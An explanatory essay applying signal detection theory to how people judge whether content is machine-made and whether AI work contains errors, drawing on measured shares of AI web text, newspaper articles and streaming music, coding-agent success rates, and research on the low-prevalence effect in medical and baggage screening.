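# How the Spread of Machine Output Changes Human Judgments of Authenticity and Error

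## How common machine output is, and the mistakes reviewers can make

People now face two judgments about much of what they read, watch, hear or check. They judge authenticity when they decide whether a machine made something, and error when they decide whether a machine's work is wrong. A picture editor who gets a photograph from a stranger has to judge its authenticity, and so does a reader who finds a news article suspiciously smooth. A programmer reviewing code from an AI system already knows what wrote it and is judging whether it has errors.

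People can't be certain of either judgment, so each person settles, usually without noticing, on how much evidence is enough to say yes. Psychologists call that amount the threshold. They have found, with much of the research done on people looking for tumours in scans or weapons in luggage, that the threshold changes with how often people expect the answer to be yes. The thing a person is looking for is the target, and the share of targets among the items that person judges is the base rate, or prevalence. In the authenticity judgment, the targets are machine output, meaning text, images, audio, video, code or decisions that an AI system produced wholly or largely by itself. In the error judgment, the targets are pieces of machine work that contain a mistake.

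Machines make a growing share of what exists, and their work is wrong less often as models improve. If people's thresholds follow the base rates of machine authorship and machine error, the same person could become quicker to call things machine-made and slower to find fault with what machines make. The size of each effect depends on the actual rates, which are better measured for some kinds of material than for others.

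### The share of machine output

The most careful measurement for web text comes from Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that regularly scans the web and keeps the text of the pages it reaches. The pages came from 71 scans between January 2019 and August 2026. A plain random sample would have contained very few pages from the best-connected sites, so they ranked sites by PageRank, which scores a site by the number and importance of the sites linking to it, and divided the ranking into six tiers. From each scan they drew 20,000 sites across the tiers, including every site in the top tier, and picked pages at random within each site. They then weighted the results so that each kind of page counted in proportion to its real numbers.

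They then ran detection software on the pages. Such software errs in both directions, so the share of pages it flags is not the share that machines wrote. If p is the true share, h the fraction of machine pages the software catches and f the fraction of human pages it flags by mistake, then

flagged share = p × h + (1 − p) × f

and anyone who knows h and f can work back to p. Software that catches 72% of machine text and wrongly flags 5% of human text would flag about 21% of pages when the true share is 24%. Visokay and colleagues estimated f from scans made before 2022, when language models wrote almost nothing on the web and nearly every flag had to be a mistake. They estimated h from collections of texts of known origin. Their full model combines two detectors, lets the error rates differ between kinds of page, and carries the uncertainty about those rates through to the final figure.

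An estimated 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had generated or edited. The 95% credible interval is 22.9% to 24.4%, meaning that, given the model, there is a 95% probability that the true value is in that range. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since.

The share varied widely around that average. It was 11.6% on the most central sites, which include WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union's pages. It was 27.5% on the least central ones, such as the sites of hair salons, roofing contractors and dog-walking services, which make up most of the web by number of sites. The share was 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English. It was 29.5% for pages on .com addresses and around 6% for those on .gov and .edu. Someone who spends the day comparing small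 firms' websites therefore faces a base rate at least four times that of someone who spends it on government pages.

The 24% may be too high for the present purpose because it includes AI-edited text, such as a page that a person wrote and a language model polished, which is a looser category than machine output as defined above. It may also be too low because the two detectors tend to miss the same pages, which Visokay and colleagues say biases their model towards understating the share. Coverage is a bigger limit. Common Crawl does not reach pages behind logins or inside apps, which rules out many of the large social media platforms, and the analysis left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text. It also did not cover images or video. Many arguments over whether something is real involve the kinds of material it left out.

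Newspapers had a lower share, at least in the summer of 2025. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran 186,507 articles from 1,528 American newspapers through a commercial detector called Pangram. It labelled 5.2% of the articles as AI-generated and 3.9% as a mixture of human and machine writing, for a total of 9.1%. It flagged 1.7% of articles in papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% in smaller papers. At the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, it flagged 4.5% of opinion articles and 0.7% of news articles.

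These are raw flags from a single detector, without the kind of correction the web study made. This matters less because in tests Pangram wrongly flagged fewer than one in a thousand human texts. The age of the data is a more serious problem. The web figure has climbed by roughly eight points a year since early 2025, and the newspaper figure has probably risen too. Newspapers also rarely tell readers when they use AI. Russell and colleagues checked 200 flagged articles by hand and found that only seven disclosed any use of it.

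### What machines produce and what people encounter

These figures describe how much machine output exists, but a person's base rate depends on how much of it that person encounters. The two can differ widely, as they do in music.

Deezer, a French streaming service, runs its own detector on the music it receives and has reported a rising share of AI-generated tracks. It published *28% of all music delivered to streaming is now fully AI-generated* (2025) in September, *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) the following April, and *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) in July. Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reports that by October the service was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days.

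Yet those tracks account for only 1–3% of streams, partly because Deezer keeps the tracks it detects out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, so listeners have to search for them or find them some other way. The stream count also overstates how much people listen to them. Wendel reports that up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, generated by stream manipulation rather than by people who wanted to hear the songs. If that proportion still held, genuine plays of AI tracks would be roughly 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams.

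So an employee who screens Deezer's uploads on a busy day should expect about half the tracks to be machine-made, while a listener should expect perhaps three in a hundred at most. Although both are judging the same sort of recording, they should not use the same threshold for deciding that a track is machine-made. A listener who has read only the headline about uploads may well use the employee's threshold.

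Another Deezer figure is compatible with this, though it seems to contradict it. The Decoder's *Free Deezer tool lets users on any streaming service check their playlists* quotes the company's chief executive as saying that 43% of people who move to Deezer from other services already have AI tracks in their playlists. This is the share of people with at least one AI track, and it can be high even if few tracks are machine-made. If 1% of tracks were machine-made, a playlist of 56 tracks picked at random would have a 43% chance of containing at least one. The share of tracks is the figure relevant to judging any single song.

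The web has a milder version of the same gap. Over the whole period that Visokay and colleagues studied, the most central tier held about 4% of pages but 30% of PageRank, which they use as a stand-in for where a person following links at random would spend time. Since central sites have the least AI text, that person should see less of it than the 24% average suggests. But real readers arrive through search engines, feeds and chatbots rather than following links at random, so the PageRank weighting does not measure what they see.

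### What people believe the share to be

A person's threshold can respond only to the base rate they expect, and much less is known about what people expect than about the actual share of machine output. One expert who has given a public figure is Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist well known for his work on deepfakes. CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* reported in October 2026 that he estimates half of the content widely viewed on the internet is fake.

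Farid's estimate of half is about twice the measured share for web pages, but the two numbers describe different things. "Fake" is a different category from "machine-made". An old photograph with a false caption is fake even if no machine touched it, and an automated weather report may be entirely accurate. Farid's estimate also concerns content that many people view, while Visokay and colleagues counted pages whether or not anyone opened them. The estimate is an expert's judgment, with no sample from which to calculate an error range. It could be close to the truth or far from it for video on social platforms, which the measurements above do not cover. It cannot serve as the base rate for an ordinary web page, a newspaper article or a song, because measurements exist for those and they are lower.

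Everyday experience may do little to correct a mistaken idea of how common machine output is. In a survey for Deezer in November 2025, the polling company Ipsos played two AI songs and one real one to 9,000 people in eight countries. Wendel reports that 97% could not tell the difference. People who cannot recognise machine-made songs cannot count them, so their idea of how many there are presumably comes from news reports, experts, and the few cases that somebody exposed.

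### How often machine work is wrong

Judgments of error also have a base rate, but an overall average would be nearly useless because the rate depends so heavily on the task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimates how often the company's coding agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step work) complete research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, and 25% of the time when writing the code that runs and serves models. Both estimates cover August to mid-October.

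The agents failed or needed help on 21% of one kind of task and 75% of the other. A reviewer who expects "AI work" to be equally reliable in the monitoring reports and the serving code will badly misjudge at least one of them.

Unaided completion rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report from the evaluation organisation METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also find that capabilities are improving, and add that they are becoming harder to measure. This is a problem for anyone who needs to know the error rate to review well.

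Reviewers want to know what share of delivered work contains a mistake, and OpenAI's figures are only a rough proxy for that. The figures measure unaided completion, meaning whether an agent finished without a human having to step in. An agent that needed help may still have delivered good work, and one that finished alone may have left a fault that nobody has found yet.

The other caution, which OpenAI itself gave, is that researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents. If people respond to better models by giving them harder jobs, the error rate in the work a reviewer sees may hardly move, or may even rise, while the error rate on any fixed task falls. The claim that errors are becoming rarer is therefore safest for routine work that stays the same from month to month, and weakest for work near the limit of what the models can do.

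The number of errors can rise even as the error rate falls. If the error rate halves while the volume of machine work triples, there are half again as many errors, and there is more correct work around each one than before.

Published text gives an older estimate of how high the error rate could be. Russell and colleagues found hallucinations, or claims the model had made up, in 41% of the newspaper articles from summer 2025 that the detector labelled as AI-generated. Models of that time produced those articles, and many errors were evidently getting through whatever checks the newspapers applied.

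### Hits, misses and false alarms

A reviewer who answers yes or no can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. Reporting a target is a hit, and failing to report one is a miss. Reporting something that is not a target, such as a real photograph called AI-made, is a false alarm. Not reporting a non-target is a correct rejection.

Suppose two reviewers look at the same 100 images, of which 20 are machine-made and 80 are photographs. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

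| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-made, reported (hits) | 15 | 10 |
| Machine-made, passed over (misses) | 5 | 10 |
| Real, reported (false alarms) | 8 | 2 |
| Real, left alone (correct rejections) | 72 | 78 |

Reviewer A catches more of the machine-made images but also accuses four times as many real photographs, so the higher catch rate alone doesn't show that A is better at telling the two apart. Signal detection theory, the standard account of such judgments, separates a viewer's ability to tell real from machine-made images from the viewer's readiness to call an image machine-made. It assumes that every image gives the viewer some amount of evidence of being machine-made, that the amounts for machine-made and real images form two overlapping bell curves, and that the viewer calls an image machine-made whenever the evidence passes a certain threshold.

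Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. It measures how well a person can tell targets from non-targets, whatever that person's readiness to say yes. The threshold, or criterion, written c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the peaks. A positive c means reluctance to report a target. With H for the proportion of targets reported, F for the proportion of non-targets reported, and z for the function that turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve,

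d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

For Reviewer A, H is 15/20 and F is 8/80, which gives a d′ of about 1.96 and a c of about 0.30. For Reviewer B, H is 10/20 and F is 2/80. The d′ is again about 1.96, and c is about 0.98. The two see equally well. B simply wants more evidence before saying yes. (The word "sensitivity" has another use in medicine and in software testing, where it means H alone. Visokay and colleagues use it that way for their detectors.)

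The same terms apply to reviewing machine work. A miss is a bug or an invented fact that the reviewer lets through, and a false alarm is sound work that the reviewer sends back for correction. In either judgment, moving the threshold without changing d′ reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. The best threshold depends on the base rate and on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

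The percentage of correct answers shows almost none of this. A judges 87 images correctly and B judges 88. A reviewer who never reported an image would judge 80 correctly, or 97 if only three of the 100 were machine-made, and would catch none of the machine-made images.

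## How far a reviewer's threshold should move with the base rate

Reviewers who want to minimize harm should report an item whenever the expected harm of passing it over is greater than that of reporting it. The psychologists David Green and John Swets formalized this principle in their 1966 book on signal detection theory. Landy derives the resulting rule step by step in *Signal Detection Theory*, written for a handbook of research methods.

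### The rule

Let q be the probability that an item is a target, given everything the reviewer has seen of it. Reporting the item risks a false alarm with probability 1 − q, and passing it over risks a miss with probability q. Reporting is therefore the better choice when

q × cost of a miss > (1 − q) × cost of a false alarm

The harm of a false alarm here means how much worse it is to flag a genuine item than to leave it alone. The harm of a miss is how much worse it is to pass over a target than to catch it. If the two harms are equal, the reviewer should flag any item that is more likely than not to be a target. If a false alarm is five times as harmful as a miss, the reviewer should flag an item only when q, the probability that it is a target, exceeds 5/6, or about 83%.

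The base rate comes in through q. Before looking at an item, a reviewer who knows the base rate p can put the odds that it is a target at p/(1 − p). Looking at the item multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often targets produce evidence of that strength than non-targets do. Putting the two steps together, the reviewer should report a target when the likelihood ratio exceeds

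β = [(1 − p)/p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

If one item in five is a target, non-targets outnumber targets by four to one. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, a reviewer then needs evidence that favours "target" by more than four to one to justify calling an item a target.

Turning β into a position on the evidence scale requires the shape of the two curves. If both are normal curves of the same width, and evidence x is measured in standard deviations from the midpoint between the peaks, the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio is x × d′. The best threshold is the point where that product equals ln β:

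c = ln β / d′

Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, give the formula in this form. The logarithm turns the product inside β into a sum, so the base rate and the penalties for errors shift the threshold by separate amounts that add together.

### One judge at three base rates

The table describes a judge of images whose d′ is 1.29, a value from a deepfake experiment covered in a later section. In its first three rows, both kinds of mistake count as equally serious.

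| Base rate of machine-made images | Cost of a false alarm relative to a miss | β | c | Machine-made images caught | Genuine images wrongly flagged | All images judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 4 | 1.07 | 33% | 4% | 83% |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 74% | 26% | 74% |
| 75% | 1 | 0.33 | −0.85 | 93% | 58% | 80% |
| 75% | 5 | 1.67 | 0.40 | 60% | 15% | 66% |

The judge's eyesight and knowledge are the same in every row, but a judge using the ideal threshold would flag 4% of genuine images at a 20% base rate and 58% at a 75% base rate. A judge who kept the threshold suited to a 20% base rate after the rate had risen to 75% would get 49% of images right, slightly worse than tossing a coin.

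When 75% of images are machine-made, the most accurate judge wrongly flags most of the genuine ones. In a hundred images, moving from the neutral threshold (c = 0) to the ideal one catches about 14 more of the 75 machine-made images and wrongly flags about 8 more of the 25 genuine ones, so the judge makes about 6 fewer errors. An image in the middle of the scale looks equally typical of both kinds, but it is three times as likely to be machine-made because there are three times as many machine-made images. At the ideal threshold, the judge therefore accepts an image as genuine only if it looks more than three times as typical of genuine images as of machine-made ones, and 42% of genuine images do.

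One reviewer can encounter base rates this far apart in a single day. OpenAI's coding agents failed or needed help on 21% of monitoring tasks and 75% of tasks that involved writing code to serve models. If we treat these figures as rough error rates, a reviewer with a d′ of 1.29 who considers missed errors and false alarms equally bad should query about 5% of the sound monitoring reports and 58% of the sound code.

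### What the mistakes cost

Accuracy is the right goal only if the two mistakes do equal harm. Telling a photographer that a genuine picture is machine-made may do far more harm than letting a machine-made picture through. In the last row of the table, a false accusation counts as five times as harmful as a miss. The threshold becomes strict again, although three images in four are still machine-made. The judge now gets only 66% of images right, but the total harm for a hundred images drops from about 78 to about 49, counting each miss as 1 and each false accusation as 5.

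In this example, the base rate favours a more lenient threshold by a factor of three, but a false accusation is five times as bad as a miss, which favours a stricter one by a factor of five. The threshold should therefore be strict overall. The two factors would cancel if a false accusation were only three times as bad as a miss. With a ratio of five, the threshold should turn lenient only once the base rate passes 83%.

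The consequences of errors can also favor a different threshold than the base rate does. In Landy's example, a false alarm by an airport baggage screener leads to a closer search and an annoyed passenger, while a miss could let a bomb onto a plane. A lenient threshold for flagging bags makes sense given those consequences, even though weapons are rare enough that the base rate alone would justify a strict one.

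Reviewers of machine work are often in the screener's position. Suppose one piece of code in twenty contains a fault and the reviewer's d′ is again 1.29. If a missed fault and a needless second look are equally bad, the ideal reviewer would catch only about 5% of the faults, which makes the review nearly pointless. If a missed fault is 19 times as bad, β returns to 1 and the reviewer should catch 74%. An organisation that wants its reviewers to find rare errors therefore has to treat misses as much worse than false alarms and accept the extra checking.

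### When the evidence runs out

The formula divides by d′, so the harder it is to tell the two kinds of item apart, the further the threshold should move for the same β. Locke and Robinson make the corresponding point that the higher a person's sensitivity, the more they should rely on the evidence and the less on any prior leaning. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the ideal judge would do the following.

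| d′ | Base rate 20%: machine-made caught / genuine flagged | Base rate 75%: machine-made caught / genuine flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 62% / 5% | 94% / 33% |
| 1.29 | 33% / 4% | 93% / 58% |
| 0.50 | 0.6% / 0.1% | 99% / 97% |

In the last row, the images barely affect the judge's answers. The judge calls almost nothing machine-made at a base rate of 20% and almost everything machine-made at 75%. When d′ is zero, the likelihood ratio is 1 for every image, so the best judge gives the same answer every time. If the two kinds of error are equally bad, that answer is "machine-made" when the base rate is above half and "genuine" when it is below.

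If generators keep improving, human judges will move down this table. Ipsos's survey for Deezer, in which 97% of listeners could not tell AI songs from a real one, gives no d′, but it suggests that music may already be near the bottom. Verdicts then depend less on the item and more on the base rate the judge assumes. Suppose two people with a d′ of 0.5 look at the same genuine photographs, and one thinks 20% of such pictures are machine-made while the other thinks 75% are. If both apply the rule perfectly, the first will accept practically all the photographs and the second will reject practically all of them. Because they disagree about the base rate, looking harder at the photographs will not settle their disagreement.

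Small differences in the estimated base rate also matter more when d′ is lower. With a d′ of 1.29, a judge whose estimate rises from 45% to 55% should go from flagging 21% of genuine images to flagging 31%. With a d′ of 0.5, the same change should raise the share flagged from 26% to 56%.

### How far people actually move

Psychologists have known for decades that real people, unlike the ideal judge described so far, move their thresholds in the right direction but usually not far enough. In an early example, *A comparison of recognition memory to numerical decision* (Healy and Kubovy, 1977), people judged whether a five-digit number was the height of a man or a woman, and their thresholds moved with the odds in the direction the theory predicts.

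There is now strong evidence that people set stricter thresholds when targets are rarer. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched displays for a target. Each comparison set a base rate of 40–60% against one of 1–30%. Thresholds were much stricter at the lower base rate, and the shift tended to be larger when the gap between the base rates was larger. Sensitivity (d′) did not change reliably, which supports treating it as separate from the threshold (c). Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, so the average may be inflated. The analysis did not compare people's thresholds with the ideal ones.

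Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of base rates and payoffs in *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*. They recruited 319 people online, showed them two squares for 300 milliseconds, one with 100 dots and one with 85, and asked them to pick the square with more dots. On some trials, a cue indicated that one side was three times as likely to be correct. On others, it indicated that a correct answer on one side would earn three points instead of one. The ideal shift is the same for both cues because β is 3 in each case.

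Judging by the medians, people moved their thresholds 70% to 79% of the ideal distance when the cue was about likelihood, but only 28% to 41% when it was about points. However, the likelihood cues were right on 66% of trials, not the 75% implied by the three-to-one odds people were told. People therefore moved less than the stated odds called for but more than the true odds justified, and they got no feedback that would have shown them the error. The points were exactly as announced, so the shortfall for points is more trustworthy than the one for likelihood.

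Locke and Robinson found a similar shortfall when they reanalysed an experiment that paid people four times as much for correctly identifying a high tone as a low one. The ideal threshold was −0.4, where 0 is neutral. Healthy volunteers averaged −0.13, about a third of the ideal shift, and people with anxiety or low mood averaged 0.05, a slight shift in the wrong direction.

If people judging images, like people counting dots, adjusted more for base rates than for how bad each error is, they could wrongly flag many more genuine images than they should. For the earlier judge, who faces a base rate of 75% and for whom a false accusation is five times as bad as a miss, the ideal threshold is strict and wrongly flags 15% of genuine images. If that judge made three-quarters of the proper adjustment for the base rate but only a third of the proper adjustment for the difference in harm between the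 errors, the threshold would be lenient and wrongly flag 34%. This extrapolates from laboratory tasks in which nobody judged AI material. It also assumes that the two adjustments add, and Landy notes that in some experiments they did not.

One explanation for the shortfall is that people distort probabilities, treating likely things as less likely than they are and unlikely things as more likely. Ackermann and Landy (2015), in *Suboptimal decision criteria are predicted by subjectively weighted probabilities and rewards*, tested this by measuring how each participant weighed probabilities and money in a series of lottery choices. The participants then judged which side of a screen a faint pattern had appeared on, with the odds and rewards varying between sides. Their thresholds were not close to ideal, even when the ideal was calculated from each person's own distorted weights. The best predictor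 was how steeply a person's subjective gain rose as the threshold moved away from neutral. People seem to move their thresholds according to how much they expect to gain from the first step, without finding the point where the gain is greatest.

People who move their threshold only halfway to the ideal lose little accuracy. At a base rate of 75%, when both kinds of error are equally bad, a judge with a d′ of 1.29 gets 74% right at the neutral threshold, 79% after moving halfway and 80% after moving all the way. Since most of the gain comes in the first half of the move, people who stop there have little reason to notice that they have stopped short.

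*Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* outlines a model in which people set the wrong threshold when they misjudge the base rate, how much each kind of error matters, or how closely non-targets resemble targets. Misjudging the resemblance amounts to misjudging one's own d′. At a base rate of 75%, someone who believes their d′ is 2 when it is 1.29 will move the threshold by 0.55 when they should move it by 0.85. People who overrate their skill at spotting machine output are therefore likely to adjust too little for how common it is.

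People may also be choosing better thresholds than the formula suggests. Landy describes the argument that the random variation in people's evidence does not follow a normal curve. If it instead follows a curve such as the more sharply peaked Laplace distribution, the thresholds people choose could be the best ones.

The shortfall seems to grow as evidence weakens, and the evidence available to human judges of AI material is getting weaker. In *Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism*, people's thresholds were further from the ideal at lower visual contrast, with no difference between the autistic and comparison groups. Part of this is mathematical, because the ideal threshold moves towards infinity as d′ falls, and a person could match it only by ignoring the evidence almost completely.

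### Where AI material breaks the assumptions

The formula for c assumes that the two curves have a fixed position and the same width. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, notes that the widths often differ in real data. If machine-made items vary more than genuine ones, the curves cross twice, and Landy shows that the best judge then needs two thresholds, one for reporting items with unusually strong evidence and another for reporting those with unusually weak evidence. A mixture of crude and very polished generators could well produce that pattern, though this is a guess about AI material.

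The curves for machine output also move whenever a new generator comes into use. A clue that separated the two kinds of image last year may be useless now, and the judge may not find out. Even in simple settings, people are poor at learning where to set a threshold. Norton, Fleming and colleagues (2017), in *Suboptimal Criterion Learning in Static and Dynamic Environments*, found that people judging the orientation of shapes learned a threshold suboptimally whether conditions changed or stayed the same.

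The theory assumes that each item belongs to one of two curves, human or machine, but a human draft that a language model has polished is a bit of both. Both the web and newspaper measurements included plenty of such text. Before choosing a threshold, the judge has to decide how much machine involvement counts as machine-written.

The judge must also know the base rate. With a d′ of 1.29 and equal costs, a Deezer listener who knew that AI tracks make up at most 3% of streams would wrongly flag about 4 in 10,000 genuine songs. A listener who instead used the 50% from a headline about uploads would wrongly flag 26% of genuine songs. People may give such headlines less weight than the rule requires, which would reduce the error. *Base-rate sensitivity through implicit learning* describes a large body of research in which people underuse base rates they read in a summary, and several studies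 in which they respond to base rates they encounter directly. But direct experience teaches people the base rate only if they eventually find out the right answers, and someone scrolling past a picture rarely learns who or what made it.

The harm done by each kind of error is the least settled of the three quantities. A teacher who suspects an essay, a reader who dismisses a review and an editor holding a picture from a war zone might have the same d′ and face the same base rate, but they should still use different thresholds because their mistakes do different amounts of harm. Much of the harm of a false accusation falls on the person accused, and the judge may never see it. A judge who counts only the embarrassment of being fooled will set the threshold too low, even when applying the rule correctly.

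## Why rare targets are missed in medical imaging and baggage screening

Most women screened for breast cancer do not have it, and most bags screened at airports contain nothing dangerous. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, puts the rate of cancer in North American breast screening at three or four cases per thousand women. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are this rare than when they are common. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and attribute it mainly to people needing stronger evidence before they report a rare target.

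### How researchers found the effect

In the 1960s, psychologists found that people watching for brief signals missed more of them when the signals were rare. Radiologists can look at a mammogram for as long as they want, but papers by Harold Kundel in 1982 and 2000, as Caruso and colleagues recount, suggested that low rates of disease could bias their decisions too. If so, radiologists' hit rate in a study full of sick patients is a poor guide to their hit rate in a clinic where almost everyone is well.

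David Gur and colleagues tested in a laboratory whether the share of diseased cases affects how accurately radiologists detect disease. According to the project's grant record on Grantome, they planned to vary that share from about 33% down to about 2%. They published their results in 2003 and reported no significant effect.

Their measure of accuracy, the area under the ROC curve, explains much of this result. The curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under it is the probability that a reader gives a higher rating to a randomly chosen diseased case than to a randomly chosen healthy one. Readers who become stricter move to a different point on the same curve, so the area stays the same even though they miss more disease. The finding is therefore good evidence that the base rate did not change sensitivity (d′), but it provides little evidence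 about the threshold.

Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2007), in *The Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment*, re-examined the same kind of data to see whether the base rate had changed readers' confidence ratings. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, report that it had, in a way that fits a shift in the threshold.

By then, psychologists had found a much stronger effect in people with no medical training. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered displays that imitated luggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only one display in a hundred did. Their false alarms fell as their misses rose, as happens when people apply a stricter threshold. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*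 cites later experiments in which untrained people missed 40% or more of targets when at most a tenth of displays contained one.

### Two thresholds

Wolfe and Michael Van Wert's 2010 account of the low-prevalence effect is based on the many small decisions a person makes while searching a suitcase, before giving an answer about the whole bag. The searcher picks out one object, compares it with what a target should look like, and either reports a target or moves on to the next object. This process depends on two thresholds. The identification threshold is how much evidence the searcher needs before calling an object a target, and the quitting threshold is how long the searcher goes on without finding anything before answering "no target".

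When targets become rare, searchers demand more evidence before calling an object a target (a stricter identification threshold) and give up sooner (a lower quitting threshold). As a result, they can dismiss a weapon they have looked at directly or stop searching before they reach it. Both changes also reduce false alarms, because searchers mistake fewer harmless objects for targets and inspect fewer of them.

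Suppose each bag holds ten objects, at most one of them a weapon, and the screener inspects them in random order. A screener who inspects nine objects in each bag and recognises 90% of the weapons inspected will catch 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of all weapons.

| What changes when weapons become rare | Objects inspected | Inspected weapons recognised | Harmless objects mistaken for weapons | Weapons missed | Clean bags stopped | c | d′ |
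|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 90% | 1% | 19% | 9% | 0.24 | 2.24 |
| Stricter identification threshold | 9 | 80% | 0.3% | 28% | 3% | 0.67 | 2.51 |
| Lower quitting threshold | 6 | 90% | 1% | 46% | 6% | 0.73 | 1.67 |
| Both | 6 | 80% | 0.3% | 52% | 2% | 1.08 | 2.05 |

The last two columns apply the formulas for c and d′ to the screener's answers about whole bags. The value of c rises by almost the same amount whether the screener becomes stricter about each object or stops searching sooner. An experimenter who records only yes and no answers can see that people have become more reluctant to report targets but can't easily tell why. Response times and eye movements help separate the two causes.

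Eye-tracking studies of radiologists support the idea that misses have more than one cause. Wolfe describes a long-standing classification of misses into three kinds: search errors, in which the eyes never land on the tumour; recognition errors, in which they rest on it for less than about half a second; and decision errors, in which the radiologist looks at it for longer but still does not report it. Researchers have traditionally found the three about equally common. Radiologists who give up sooner should make more search errors, and those who demand more evidence before reporting a tumour should make more decision errors.

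*Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* gives direct evidence that people adjust how long they search before quitting. The experimenters tracked people's eyes and secretly added a target to the display partway through the search to control how long it took to find. When targets turned up sooner, people also gave up sooner on displays with no target, by more than three seconds in one condition, and looked at fewer objects before giving up. Because the experiment changed how quickly people found targets but not how common targets were, it shows that the quitting threshold exists and moves with experience, but leaves open how much of the low-prevalence effect it causes.

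The distinction matters because some judgments of machine output involve much more searching than others. A programmer looking for one fault in hundreds of lines of code can miss it by stopping too early. Someone deciding whether a single portrait is machine-made has less to search, so the identification threshold probably matters more.

### When nearly everything is a target

Wolfe and Van Wert also tested the opposite case, with a target in 98% of simulated bags. People missed fewer targets and raised more false alarms, and they became much slower to answer "no target". In a second experiment, the share of bags with targets rose and fell gradually, at one stage dropping from 100% to zero over 500 bags. People's thresholds for reporting a target shifted with that share, while their sensitivity stayed about the same.

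Peltier and Becker (2017) point out in *Target-present guessing as a function of target prevalence and accumulated information* that false alarms become very common when most displays contain a target. This suggests that some people who have found nothing make an educated guess that a target is there. Such guesses are hard to reconcile with the two-threshold account, in which anyone who gives up without finding a target answers "no target".

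*Prevalence-Based Decisions Undermine Visual Search* (2013) describes an experiment in which participants could click on the target or, if they had not seen one, press a button to say that one was present anyway. They used the button more often when the search was difficult and when targets were common. Since they had not found a target, these answers came from expectation alone.

Someone who believes that most pictures are machine-made might likewise call one machine-made without noticing anything wrong with it. But nobody in these experiments judged AI material, and this kind of guessing may depend on having to give a verdict on each item. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* reports that the target rate had no effect on false alarms when people watched a continuous display and responded only if they saw something. The paper's explanation is that people have no reason to guess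 if they never have to answer "yes or no, in this display?" On that reasoning, a content moderator who must rule on every image would guess more often than someone scrolling past the same images.

### Habit as a rival explanation

People may see a rare target but press the wrong key. Someone who has answered "no target" fifty times in a row may do it again before realising that the next display contains one. Fleck and Mitroff tested this explanation in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007) by letting people take back their last answer.

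In one experiment, 20 young adults looked for a tool among photographs of toys, food, clothing and birds. Tools appeared in 50% of displays in one block, 10% in another and 2% in a third. Half the participants had an extra key that reversed their previous answer.

| Share of displays with a tool | Missed, no chance to correct | Missed, after corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
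| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Before making corrections, the people who had an extra key for correcting their answers missed 27% of the rarest tools, close to the 31% missed by people without the key. They then corrected most of those errors, though no one had told them they had made any. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that rarity mainly causes slips of action, and that low prevalence may not be a general cause of high miss rates.

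The results support the first part of that conclusion better than the second. Among people who could correct themselves, misses still rose from 4% to 10%. The rise was not statistically significant, but the group had only ten people, and each saw just 20 tools in the rarest block. Their false alarms fell from 0.8% to 0.03%. Putting those rates into the formula for c gives a threshold of about 0.33 when tools were common and 1.07 when they were rare. So even after corrections, people seem to have been much more reluctant to report a tool in the rarest block, although the calculation depends on only about a dozen false alarms.

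Other experiments also suggest that habit is not the whole explanation. In work by Wolfe and colleagues that Fleck and Mitroff discuss, people who received "speeding tickets" for answering too fast slowed down but still missed many rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff reply that the penalties may have distracted people or led them to put off starting the search. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe responded in 2009 with *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed*, whose title gives its main finding. Wolfe and Van Wert also found that people did not speed up their "target" answers when 98% of bags contained one, although they should have if repetition makes an answer automatic.

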